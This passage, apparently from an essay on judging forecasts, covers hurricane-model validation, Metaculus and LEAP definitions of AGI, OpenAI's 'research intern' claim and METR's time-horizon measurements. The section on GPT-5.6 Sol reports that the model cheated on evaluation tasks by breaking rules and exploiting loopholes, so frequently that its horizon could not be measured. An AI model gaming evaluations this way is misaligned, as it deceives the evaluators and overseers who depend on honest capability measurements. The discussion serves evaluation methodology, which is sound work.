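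0.02 × ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) = 0.0039 a year

At that rate it would take about 765 years, on average, to reach odds of 20 to one against the model.

Reviewers can make much faster progress by testing the model's parts separately. They can compare the simulated rate of landfalls with more than a century of records, the simulated winds with measurements from real storms, and the damage estimates with insurance claims. The standards require the model to reproduce known losses from past hurricanes. They also require its output to be logical, so expected claims should not rise when a building is stronger or the deductible is higher, all else being equal. A model that failed such a check would be wrong regardless of what happened in the next hurricane. Reviewers can also confirm that the program does what its documentation describes, which Minster was unable to do for M8.

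These checks catch many errors, but they are mostly retrospective. A modeller who knows the claims from past hurricanes can tune a model to fit them, as the builders of the California hybrids did with past earthquakes. A model whose parts each fit the data well may also be wrong about an extreme storm, where several inputs at once are outside the range on record.

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued more generally in *Science* in 1994 that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. Such systems are never closed, some inputs are always uncertain, and different models can fit the same observations. Agreement with data supports a model but can't establish that it is true, and they worried that official validation would suggest otherwise.

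Florida's legal language makes that misunderstanding easy. The statute refers to models the commission has found "accurate or reliable" but defines neither word. In its report, the commission defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards, and adds that accuracy does not necessarily mean exact agreement with known facts. It defines a reliable model as one that repeatedly gives statistically similar results without known bias. A homeowner who hears that the state has found a model accurate will probably think its loss estimates are close to the truth, but the finding means that a particular version of the model passed a demanding review.

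Acceptance also does not rank the models. An insurer learns that six organisations have passed, but not whose estimate to prefer when they disagree. A 2023 law lets insurers average the results, which is reasonable if the models' errors are largely independent. Averaging helps much less if all the modellers have learned from the same storms and research, and a common set of standards may make their models more similar.

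The quality of the review also depends on who does it. In November 2025 five of the commission's twelve seats were vacant: those for experts in meteorology, statistics, computer systems and insurance finance, and one for an insurance company's actuary. The visiting team covers most of these subjects, so models still get expert scrutiny, but fewer of the voting members are specialists who can question the team's findings. Outsiders can't make up for this, because the trade secrets that modellers show the reviewers stay confidential. The main exception is the publicly funded model at Florida International University. It goes through the same process, including a three-day visit in May 2025, and gives the state an estimate that doesn't come from a company selling its results to insurers.

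## Defining the event: three ways of deciding whether an AI milestone has been reached

Seismologists argue over the details of magnitude scales, but they can all assign a magnitude to an earthquake. AI researchers have no accepted scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most mental work as well as people can. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

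A month later the investor Nathan Benaich published nine predictions for the coming year in his annual *State of AI Report*. The last was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Korean for "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), observes that it is the only one of the nine with no definition. Benaich scores his own predictions, and he counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. He requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but that rule can't be applied to "AGI 2027", which has none.

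Two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Even if both define AGI as AI that matches humans at most tasks, they can disagree about which tasks count and which humans set the standard, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* explains. A forecaster therefore has to specify how to decide whether the milestone has been reached. The forecasting website Metaculus uses a list of tests, the Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel to vote, and OpenAI set itself a smaller goal and measured its own progress.

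### Four tests written in 2020

The Metaculus user Anthony (2020) asked in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* for the date on which somebody would announce such a system. The question opened on 18 January 2020 and originally used the term AGI. Its early text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to meet four criteria, all easy for a typical college-educated person.

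| Test | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on a robust version, such as the "Winogrande" set |
| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of human students from images of the exam pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data |
| *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game | Learn it from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play |

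One of the four criteria relies on the Loebner Prize, a contest for programs attempting a Turing test, in which a judge holds a conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. The contest seems to have lapsed after 2019, so a system can no longer be tested by entering it. The criterion sets no conversation length, number of judges or number of judges the system must fool, so Metaculus staff had to work out what it meant from transcripts of past contests. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one with an opponent trying to make the system fail.

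A Winograd schema is a question about what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader knows that "it" is the trophy. According to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, the designers wanted a test that programs could not pass using statistics from large collections of text, but such statistics worked far better than anyone had anticipated. Judges can still agree on the score, but a high score is now weaker evidence that the system understands the sentence.

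The SAT criterion is hard to apply because it limits how many SAT exams can be in the training data. A model trained on much of the public internet has probably seen more than ten, and outsiders can't inspect the data to check. A strict judge might therefore reject a system that gets every question right.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, claimed that systems had met three of the four criteria. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But these are three different models, and the question requires one "unified" system that could, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or identify objects while playing the game. This rule prevents a developer from combining four specialised programs and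 calling the result general. According to *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay on an OpenAI agent that operates a computer, the question has been "resolved in spirit" since 2020 but remains open because of this rule and the Atari criterion.

Meanwhile, AI systems have passed tests that look much harder. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% under the organisation's standard conditions. With an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9%, according to AGI Society. A system that can do this could probably learn one Atari game from the 1980s, but a result on a different test does not meet the criterion.

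The Metaculus question can be settled by a direct demonstration, or by a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the criteria. OpenAI could therefore settle it by stating that its system passes the four tests, if people believed the statement. Brockman's remark does not qualify, because it does not mention the tests. A company selling a model for professional work has little reason to run them, since they include old exam papers and *Montezuma's Revenge*.

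### How the expected date moved

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into one distribution over dates. The median is the date by which the group thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened. The early figures below come from The Decoder's reporting, and the others come from copies of the Metaculus pages.

| Date of reading | Median | Middle half of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
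| Early 2020 | About 2050 | |
| About a year before the next reading | October 2042 | |
| Undated, with 747 forecasters | 2026 | |
| July 2025, with 1,663 forecasters | 2 May 2027 | 28 December 2025 to 9 May 2030 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 9 January 2026 to 5 June 2030 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | |
| 2026, after mid-March | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 |

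The last copy is also undated, but it must be from after 15 March 2026. It shows 670 comments on a companion question that, according to Longterm Wiki, had 650 on that date.

The median date moved more than two decades earlier in the first few years. But the last median is four months later than the one from July 2025, even though AI systems improved a great deal in between. One likely reason is that the forecasters are predicting both whether a system will have the abilities and whether anyone will demonstrate them in a way that satisfies the rules. If the first has a 95% chance of happening by some date, and the second has a 50% chance given the first, the chance that the question resolves is only about 48%. A reader who treats the median as a forecast of AI's abilities alone will underestimate how fast AI has progressed.

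In July 2025 the group gave a one-in-four chance that the date would be 28 December 2025 or earlier. Nobody can yet score even that part of the forecast, because the question resolves to the day someone first publicly described the successful system. If someone ruled in 2027 that a model from 2025 had met the criteria, the answer would be a date in 2025.

Metaculus users keep changing their dates, as Brady did with his Peru earthquake prediction, but the site scores each forecast over the question's lifetime. If a user in 2020 predicted 2050 and in 2025 predicted 2027, both forecasts count toward the score.

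Two honest judges would probably agree on an exam score or the number of rooms explored, but they could easily disagree on the Turing test, or on whether a model that has read guides to *Montezuma's Revenge* has learned it from the screen. The list of tests therefore relies on a small panel, made up of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses, to settle disputes by majority vote.

Metaculus has a companion question with a more demanding definition. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* quotes the definition, which requires the system to reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, with judges instructed to make it difficult. The median was June 2033 in October 2025, September 2032 in March 2026 and 8 November 2030 in the latest copy. The harder test is more relevant to what people mean by AGI, but it is also harder to settle than an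 SAT paper with an answer key, because it needs an organiser, skilled judges and an agreed pass mark.

Even this version may be too weak. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a betting market on whether the system that resolves the Metaculus question will be too limited for the market's creator to comfortably call it AGI. The market stood at 76%, but with only seven traders, that is hardly more than a few people's opinion. Their reason was that a system could satisfy the wording and still be too rigid to acquire truly new abilities for itself.

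Developers can learn to pass the tests on any fixed list without gaining the wider ability that the tests were meant to represent. If the author revises the list to keep up, earlier forecasts no longer concern the same event. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* complains that prediction markets and Metaculus frustrate users by gaming resolution criteria. The complaint is understandable, but a judge who followed the spirit of the question instead of the written criteria would frustrate other users.

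### Leaving the decision to a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, this is a three-year survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records on other forecasting questions. In April and May 2026 the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

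1. In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The human standard is that of 2025.
2. It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This is much closer to what most people want to know than an Atari game is. The price limit excludes systems that are too expensive to use, and the 2025 standard keeps the target from rising as professionals start using AI. "Commercially available" excludes models that a laboratory does not release, however capable.

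"Every" is a strict requirement. A system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers would not count if it fell short in one obscure office job. Nobody is likely to test every occupation, so panellists would have to judge from incomplete evidence. A footnote in the institute's summary also describes the standard differently. It says that the system must outperform "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and top human performance is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

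A vote always produces a verdict, but another panel might produce a different one. Suppose that 48% of all qualified experts would say that AGI exists, and the institute draws a random panel of 264, the number of experts and superforecasters who completed both the first and the eighth survey. By the binomial formula, a majority of that panel would say yes about one time in four. The verdict would depend much less on who was drawn if expert opinion were lopsided, but people will argue most about a system while opinion is divided.

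The verdict could also depend on whose votes count, since LEAP surveys members of the public as well as experts. A more basic problem is that the survey is due to run for three years, while the question runs to 2100. To settle it as written, someone would have to keep the panel going for decades and replace nearly all its members. The answer would then depend on how a future group of experts understood the 2026 definition.

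The institute has already had to correct its report on an earlier question that panellists' votes will settle. That question asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. An answer of 30% for rapid progress is a forecast of its share of the vote, but is easy to mistake for a 30% probability of rapid progress. A forecaster who is certain that exactly 30% will vote for rapid progress gives the same answer as one who sees a 30% chance that everyone will, although the first is sure it will not win a majority. The AGI question avoids this problem by asking for the probability of a majority.

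### What the year 2050 means

The median expert gave an 80% probability that a majority would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

These dates are conditional on the panel recognising AGI this century. To get an unconditional probability, a reader has to multiply the conditional one by 80%.

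| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, AGI therefore reaches a 50% chance in about 2057 or 2058. This date is approximate because the two medians may come from different panellists, and no single panellist may hold both views. But anyone who reports that experts expect AGI by 2050 is overstating the forecast, which gives a 40% chance by that year.

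A conditional date is also awkward to score. According to Astral Codex Ten, prediction markets refund bets on a conditional question if the condition fails. Likewise, if no majority ever recognises AGI, a judge could score the 80% but would have no date to compare with 2050. The median also does not show how widely views vary. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts across all questions came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

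### How the panel's shorter forecasts turned out

LEAP also asks about named benchmarks and other published figures over much shorter periods, and some results are already available. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with results in October. Todd, a member of the panel, had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

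| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd's own, higher than most) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd's own, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that an AI model completes 80% of the time, in human working time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
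| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The third row comes from METR, an organisation that measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Todd counts that forecast as already beaten, but the May result was a little below the experts' median, with more than seven months left.

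The other four results have exceeded the forecasts, but that count isn't strong evidence of bias. If all five forecasts were fair medians and independent, at least four results would exceed them about 19% of the time. They are also not independent, since faster AI progress would raise all five results. The size of the errors is stronger evidence. On FrontierMath, Todd expected 97% in 2030, and AI had reached 94% more than three years early, even though he was more optimistic than most of the panel.

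Panellists did better on the economy. Todd agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and it hasn't. This makes it hard to say how much earlier the 2050 median should be in light of the benchmark results. The institute defines AGI by performance in every desk job, and a forecaster can badly underestimate mathematics scores without being equally wrong about desk jobs.

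Two honest judges would agree on most of these results because each is a published number. A mathematical discovery can be harder to settle. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems that each carry a prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, but formal validation could take several years. Until then, judges could reasonably disagree about whether the event has happened. If the solution holds up, the forecast will have been on the right side of 50%, though probably few panellists expected the event so soon.

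### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by that month. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had set the goal in a livestream in October 2025, along with a more ambitious one for March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026), AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026) and Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (MIT Technology Review, 2026) describe both goals. The table shows these descriptions beside OpenAI's later wording.

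| Source | The intern, by September 2026 | The researcher, by March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| eWeek, on the livestream | An intern-level AI research assistant | A more capable AI researcher |
| AI Productivity, on the livestream | A system that autonomously runs experiments, analyses data and makes small scientific discoveries | A fully autonomous AI researcher |
| Heaven, March 2026 | An autonomous intern that handles tasks that would take a person a few days | A full research system made up of many agents (by 2028) |
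| OpenAI, September 2026 | A system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | An automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision |

In March, the goal already included tasks lasting a few days. But OpenAI's definition drops the word "autonomous", adds "under human direction", and does not require discoveries of any size. These differences don't establish that OpenAI lowered the bar, since the earlier descriptions are journalists' summaries and may have been looser or more generous than what Altman said. OpenAI should have made the full definition public in 2025. Without it, nobody can now establish whether the system met the original goal or only the later description of it.

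Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how heavily its researchers use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the company's public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. For every eight-hour day of human work, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 days. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, though OpenAI acknowledges that it also had much more computing power.

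eWeek observes that the figure of 3.1 shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full day to the total. For Simon Willison, an independent software developer, OpenAI's adoption of coding agents in 2026 was like that of "pretty much everyone else" (Willison (2026)).

The success rates are more relevant to the definition. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a human and whether the agent had succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and the definition refers to longer tasks, which take a person a few days.

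OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose agents succeed at 50 tasks and fail at 20, and nobody can tell the outcome of another 30. Leaving out the uncertain cases gives a success rate of 71%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

The definition gives no success rate and no limit on interventions, so two honest judges could reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence. One could decide that the milestone has been reached, because the agents complete some multi-day tasks with a researcher's help and human direction is part of the definition. The other could decide that it hasn't, because an intern who needs rescuing on most longer assignments can't yet carry them out.

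Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects more broadly that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. The claim may still be true. OpenAI called its measurements preliminary and disclosed the intervention rate, even though the rate weakens its case. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called that same weekend for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, so OpenAI was not simply advertising rapid progress.

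Letting a developer do the measuring also has an advantage, because OpenAI can observe real research tasks inside the company, and these are better evidence about automated research than an exam that outsiders could set. But outsiders then have to trust its choice of tasks, its classifier and its definition of success. Florida's hurricane commission handles a similar conflict by sending specialists to inspect a firm's confidential model on site.

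OpenAI says it is making "strong progress" towards its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but the wording does not specify how much of the research the system must do or how much help it may receive. If OpenAI sets the tasks, the required success rate and the permitted number of interventions now, outsiders will at least be able to tell in 2028 whether it has changed them.

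## When the measuring scale changes: forecasts from METR's time horizon

OpenAI judged its research intern by measuring its own projects. METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, runs models from several developers on the same suite of tasks and posts the results on a public tracker. For each model it reports a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The time horizon is AI forecasting's closest equivalent to earthquake magnitude, and the tracker is its closest equivalent to an earthquake catalogue.

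### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) described the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It has four steps:

1. People with the relevant expertise attempt the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. AI models attempt the same tasks, and METR works out how often each model succeeds.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% to zero, to each model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
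4. The length of task at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a task takes people, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is shorter, at *h* × 4^(−1/β). With β = 1, a model with a 60-minute horizon would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

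METR's first suite had 170 tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) lists their subjects as software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning. It also points out the large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Forecasters use both, so a horizon in hours means little without its success rate. The 80% horizon is harder to estimate, and one participant in the discussion under *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* thought that such estimates still depended mostly on the modeller's prior assumptions.

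One of the method's main developers, writing for METR (2026), explained that the horizon refers to an amount of human labour, though people often take it for the time an AI can work unattended. A model may need only minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours. The developer added that many readers also overstate the horizon's precision.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic. A program can score all of them, none involves interacting with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. He also considers the sample of people METR timed too small and unrepresentative. These are good reasons to doubt that a model with a 40-hour horizon could take over a week of someone's job, but they matter less to a judge who only has to decide whether METR has reported a horizon of that length.

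### The extrapolation of March 2025

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They calculated that if the trend continued and the results carried over to real software work, then within five years, or by about March 2030, AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month.

Later extrapolations count a month of work as 167 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a horizon of about 60 minutes on METR's later suite. Getting from one hour to 167 takes log₂ 167, or 7.4, doublings. At seven months each, the doublings take 52 months, so the horizon would reach a month of work in mid-2029, with some margin before the deadline.

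Anyone can check the method because METR publishes its data and code. The forecast has a time limit, but its target event is loosely defined. The forecast sets no threshold for "many software tasks", and a horizon of 167 hours would not by itself show that AI could automate a month of real work. If METR measured that horizon in 2029 and software companies still needed people for month-long projects, judges could disagree about whether the forecast was right. The summary statement also gives no probability.

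In forecasts from METR's time horizon, the continued trend is the forecast itself, whereas most fields use it as the baseline. This makes the trend useful to other forecasters, provided it has one agreed slope.

### A new suite of tasks

In January METR (2026) replaced the suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. METR updated 53 tasks, removed 15 and added 73, which brought the total to 228. Most of the updates fixed tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy for a model to exploit. METR also switched to different evaluation software, which made a relatively small difference.

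The models had not changed, but their horizons did.

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

Most of the new values are within the old margins of error, but the values fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. OpenAI released GPT-5 29 months after the first GPT-4. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as GPT-4's on the old suite and 61 times as long on the new one, so the implied doubling time between the two models fell from about 188 days to 148.

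METR fitted trends from three different start years.

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The longest trend hardly changed, partly because METR had no new measurements of GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and kept their old values. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid criteria for selecting them. It still considers the new suite an improvement that justifies slightly changing the quantity being measured.

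### Projecting two years ahead

Suppose that a forecaster in February 2025 starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes. With a doubling time of *d* days, the horizon after *T* days is

60 minutes × 2^(*T*/*d*)

| Trend fitted from | Doubling time | After 12 months | After 24 months | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 hours | 13 hours | February 2029 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 hours | 48 hours | October 2027 |
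| 2024 | 89 days | 17 hours | 295 hours | December 2026 |

After two years, the fastest trend would have AI handling tasks of more than seven working weeks, 22 times as long as the slowest trend's horizon of less than two working days. The two trends use the same starting value, task suite and formula, and differ only in which old models they include.

The usual margins of error do not account for the choice of start year. METR gives a 95% range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, which would put the horizon after two years between 23 and 113 hours. The results from both other start years fall outside that range. Bakun and Lindh's margin of error for Parkfield likewise did not account for their decision to leave out the 1934 earthquake.

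Fitting the trend over a long period includes more models, but the earliest could do almost nothing on the suite. A short period reflects current training methods, but it has fewer points, and a forecaster may have picked its start after seeing where the line bends. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* compares the two by extending doubling times of seven and four months to 2030, an exercise its author calls irresponsible. At the faster rate, the projection reaches month-long tasks by the end of 2027.

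The evidence so far favours the faster trends. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The 3.6 hours projected from the 2019 trend is below that range, while the other two projections are inside it. The comparison is uneven, however, because METR fitted the faster trends to models released during those 12 months. In March 2025 the seven-month doubling time was the headline figure, although Kwa and colleagues also said that growth might have sped up since 2024.

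The same proportional increase in time horizon may also require more improvement from an AI at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results for 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve instead of the straight line METR assumes. They found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to rise from 30 minutes to five hours.

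The best models crossed most of that easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so it probably explains some of the fast growth in trends that start then. It can't explain all of it, because the horizon still rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 113 days.

### Too few long tasks

Of the 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. If the estimates are too high, the best models' horizons will be too high.

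The shortage also leaves the upper limit of the estimate uncertain. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) explains that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it completes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite, so few tasks remained that could show where its ability ended. The top of its estimated range is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 16 months of progress at the 131-day doubling time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite, then a month old, as nearly saturated.

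Having few tasks had caused problems before. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that determined most results in 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could have raised a model's horizon by training it on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally.

METR has responded by leaving models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours out of its trend lines. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, follows the same rule in its projections. This excludes unreliable values, but if some are accurate, the fitted line will rise too slowly. The paper adds that its margins reflect differences between models and ignore the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks.

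METR also makes corrections unrelated to the tasks. In March, METR (2026) explained that it had fixed a mistake in its regularization, the part of a curve-fitting program that discourages extreme values. The fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. At an 89-day doubling time, a 20% cut equals about a month of progress. That matters much less than the choice of start year, but it could easily change the outcome of a forecast whose threshold is close to the reported value.

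### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). R&D World reports the model's time horizon under this rule and two alternatives.

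| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

The highest value is 24 times the lowest. The choice of start year produced a slightly smaller gap over two years. METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement.

Each rule for scoring a run with cheating has a drawback. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model may be unable to do. Discarding the run, which seems fairer, removed the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The top of the resulting range, 11,400 hours, is nearly six years of full-time work. Cheating that METR fails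 to detect counts as success under every rule.

The choice can determine how a forecast is judged. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast what the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. This forecast is much better specified than most, since it has a date, a measurer, a success rate and a probability distribution. Under METR's usual rule, Sol would not hold the record, because Claude Mythos had scored higher, but under either alternative its horizon would have far exceeded her 80th percentile by June.

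### What METR has published since September

METR has been moving away from relying on a single number. In its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's own research, which a time horizon cannot measure directly. METR tested the model on five tasks over ten working days, including a constrained competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of judging conceptual arguments.

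The evaluated companies had some control over what outsiders could read. Anthropic could review and edit the Opus 5.5 summary before METR signed off on it, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post about Sol. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed the redactions and included a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they cannot repeat the assessment.

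On 20 November METR changed the scale again, in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on the update. METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

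A 2025 forecast of "METR's time horizon" could now refer to any of at least three sets of tasks. The newest set may well be the best measure of what AI can do, but a judge could not assume the forecaster meant that one.

### When someone else measures

OpenAI has since updated its September figures on research tasks inside the company. From March to October 2026, agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

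METR's logistic formula can turn these rates into a rough horizon. If we take the midpoints of the two bands as 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Even METR's lowest value for Sol, an OpenAI model from the middle of that period, was five times the October figure. Both estimates could be right, because OpenAI's agents were doing real research with unclear instructions and large systems, while METR's were doing self-contained tasks.

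Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data of this kind to argue that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do in practice. He also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the chart predicted. He has a strong case that the chart exaggerates current ability in practice, but the growth rate is less clear. My rough figures for the 50% horizon double about every five months, which is slower than METR's recent trends but faster than its trend since 2019. OpenAI's scale can also drift, because researchers are likely to hand over harder work as agents improve, and that would hide some of the progress.

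### What a forecast has to fix in advance

Seismologists also revise magnitudes and replace scales, but they avoid disputes by naming in advance the catalogue they will use to judge a forecast, as Jackson did in his California example.

Seismologists can often work out what an early earthquake measures on the modern scale, because the old recordings still exist and moment magnitude is based on physical quantities, the area of fault that broke and how far it slipped. METR, however, re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. Predicting a ratio between two models doesn't avoid the problem of a changed scale either, as the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4 shows.

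Forecasters therefore have to describe their scale in some detail. The table does this for an invented forecast that the longest time horizon will reach 40 hours by the end of 2027.

| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Suite and calculation | METR's suite of November 2026, with the fitting method METR published for it |
| Success rate | 50%, using the central estimate |
| Cheating | Runs with detected cheating count as failures |
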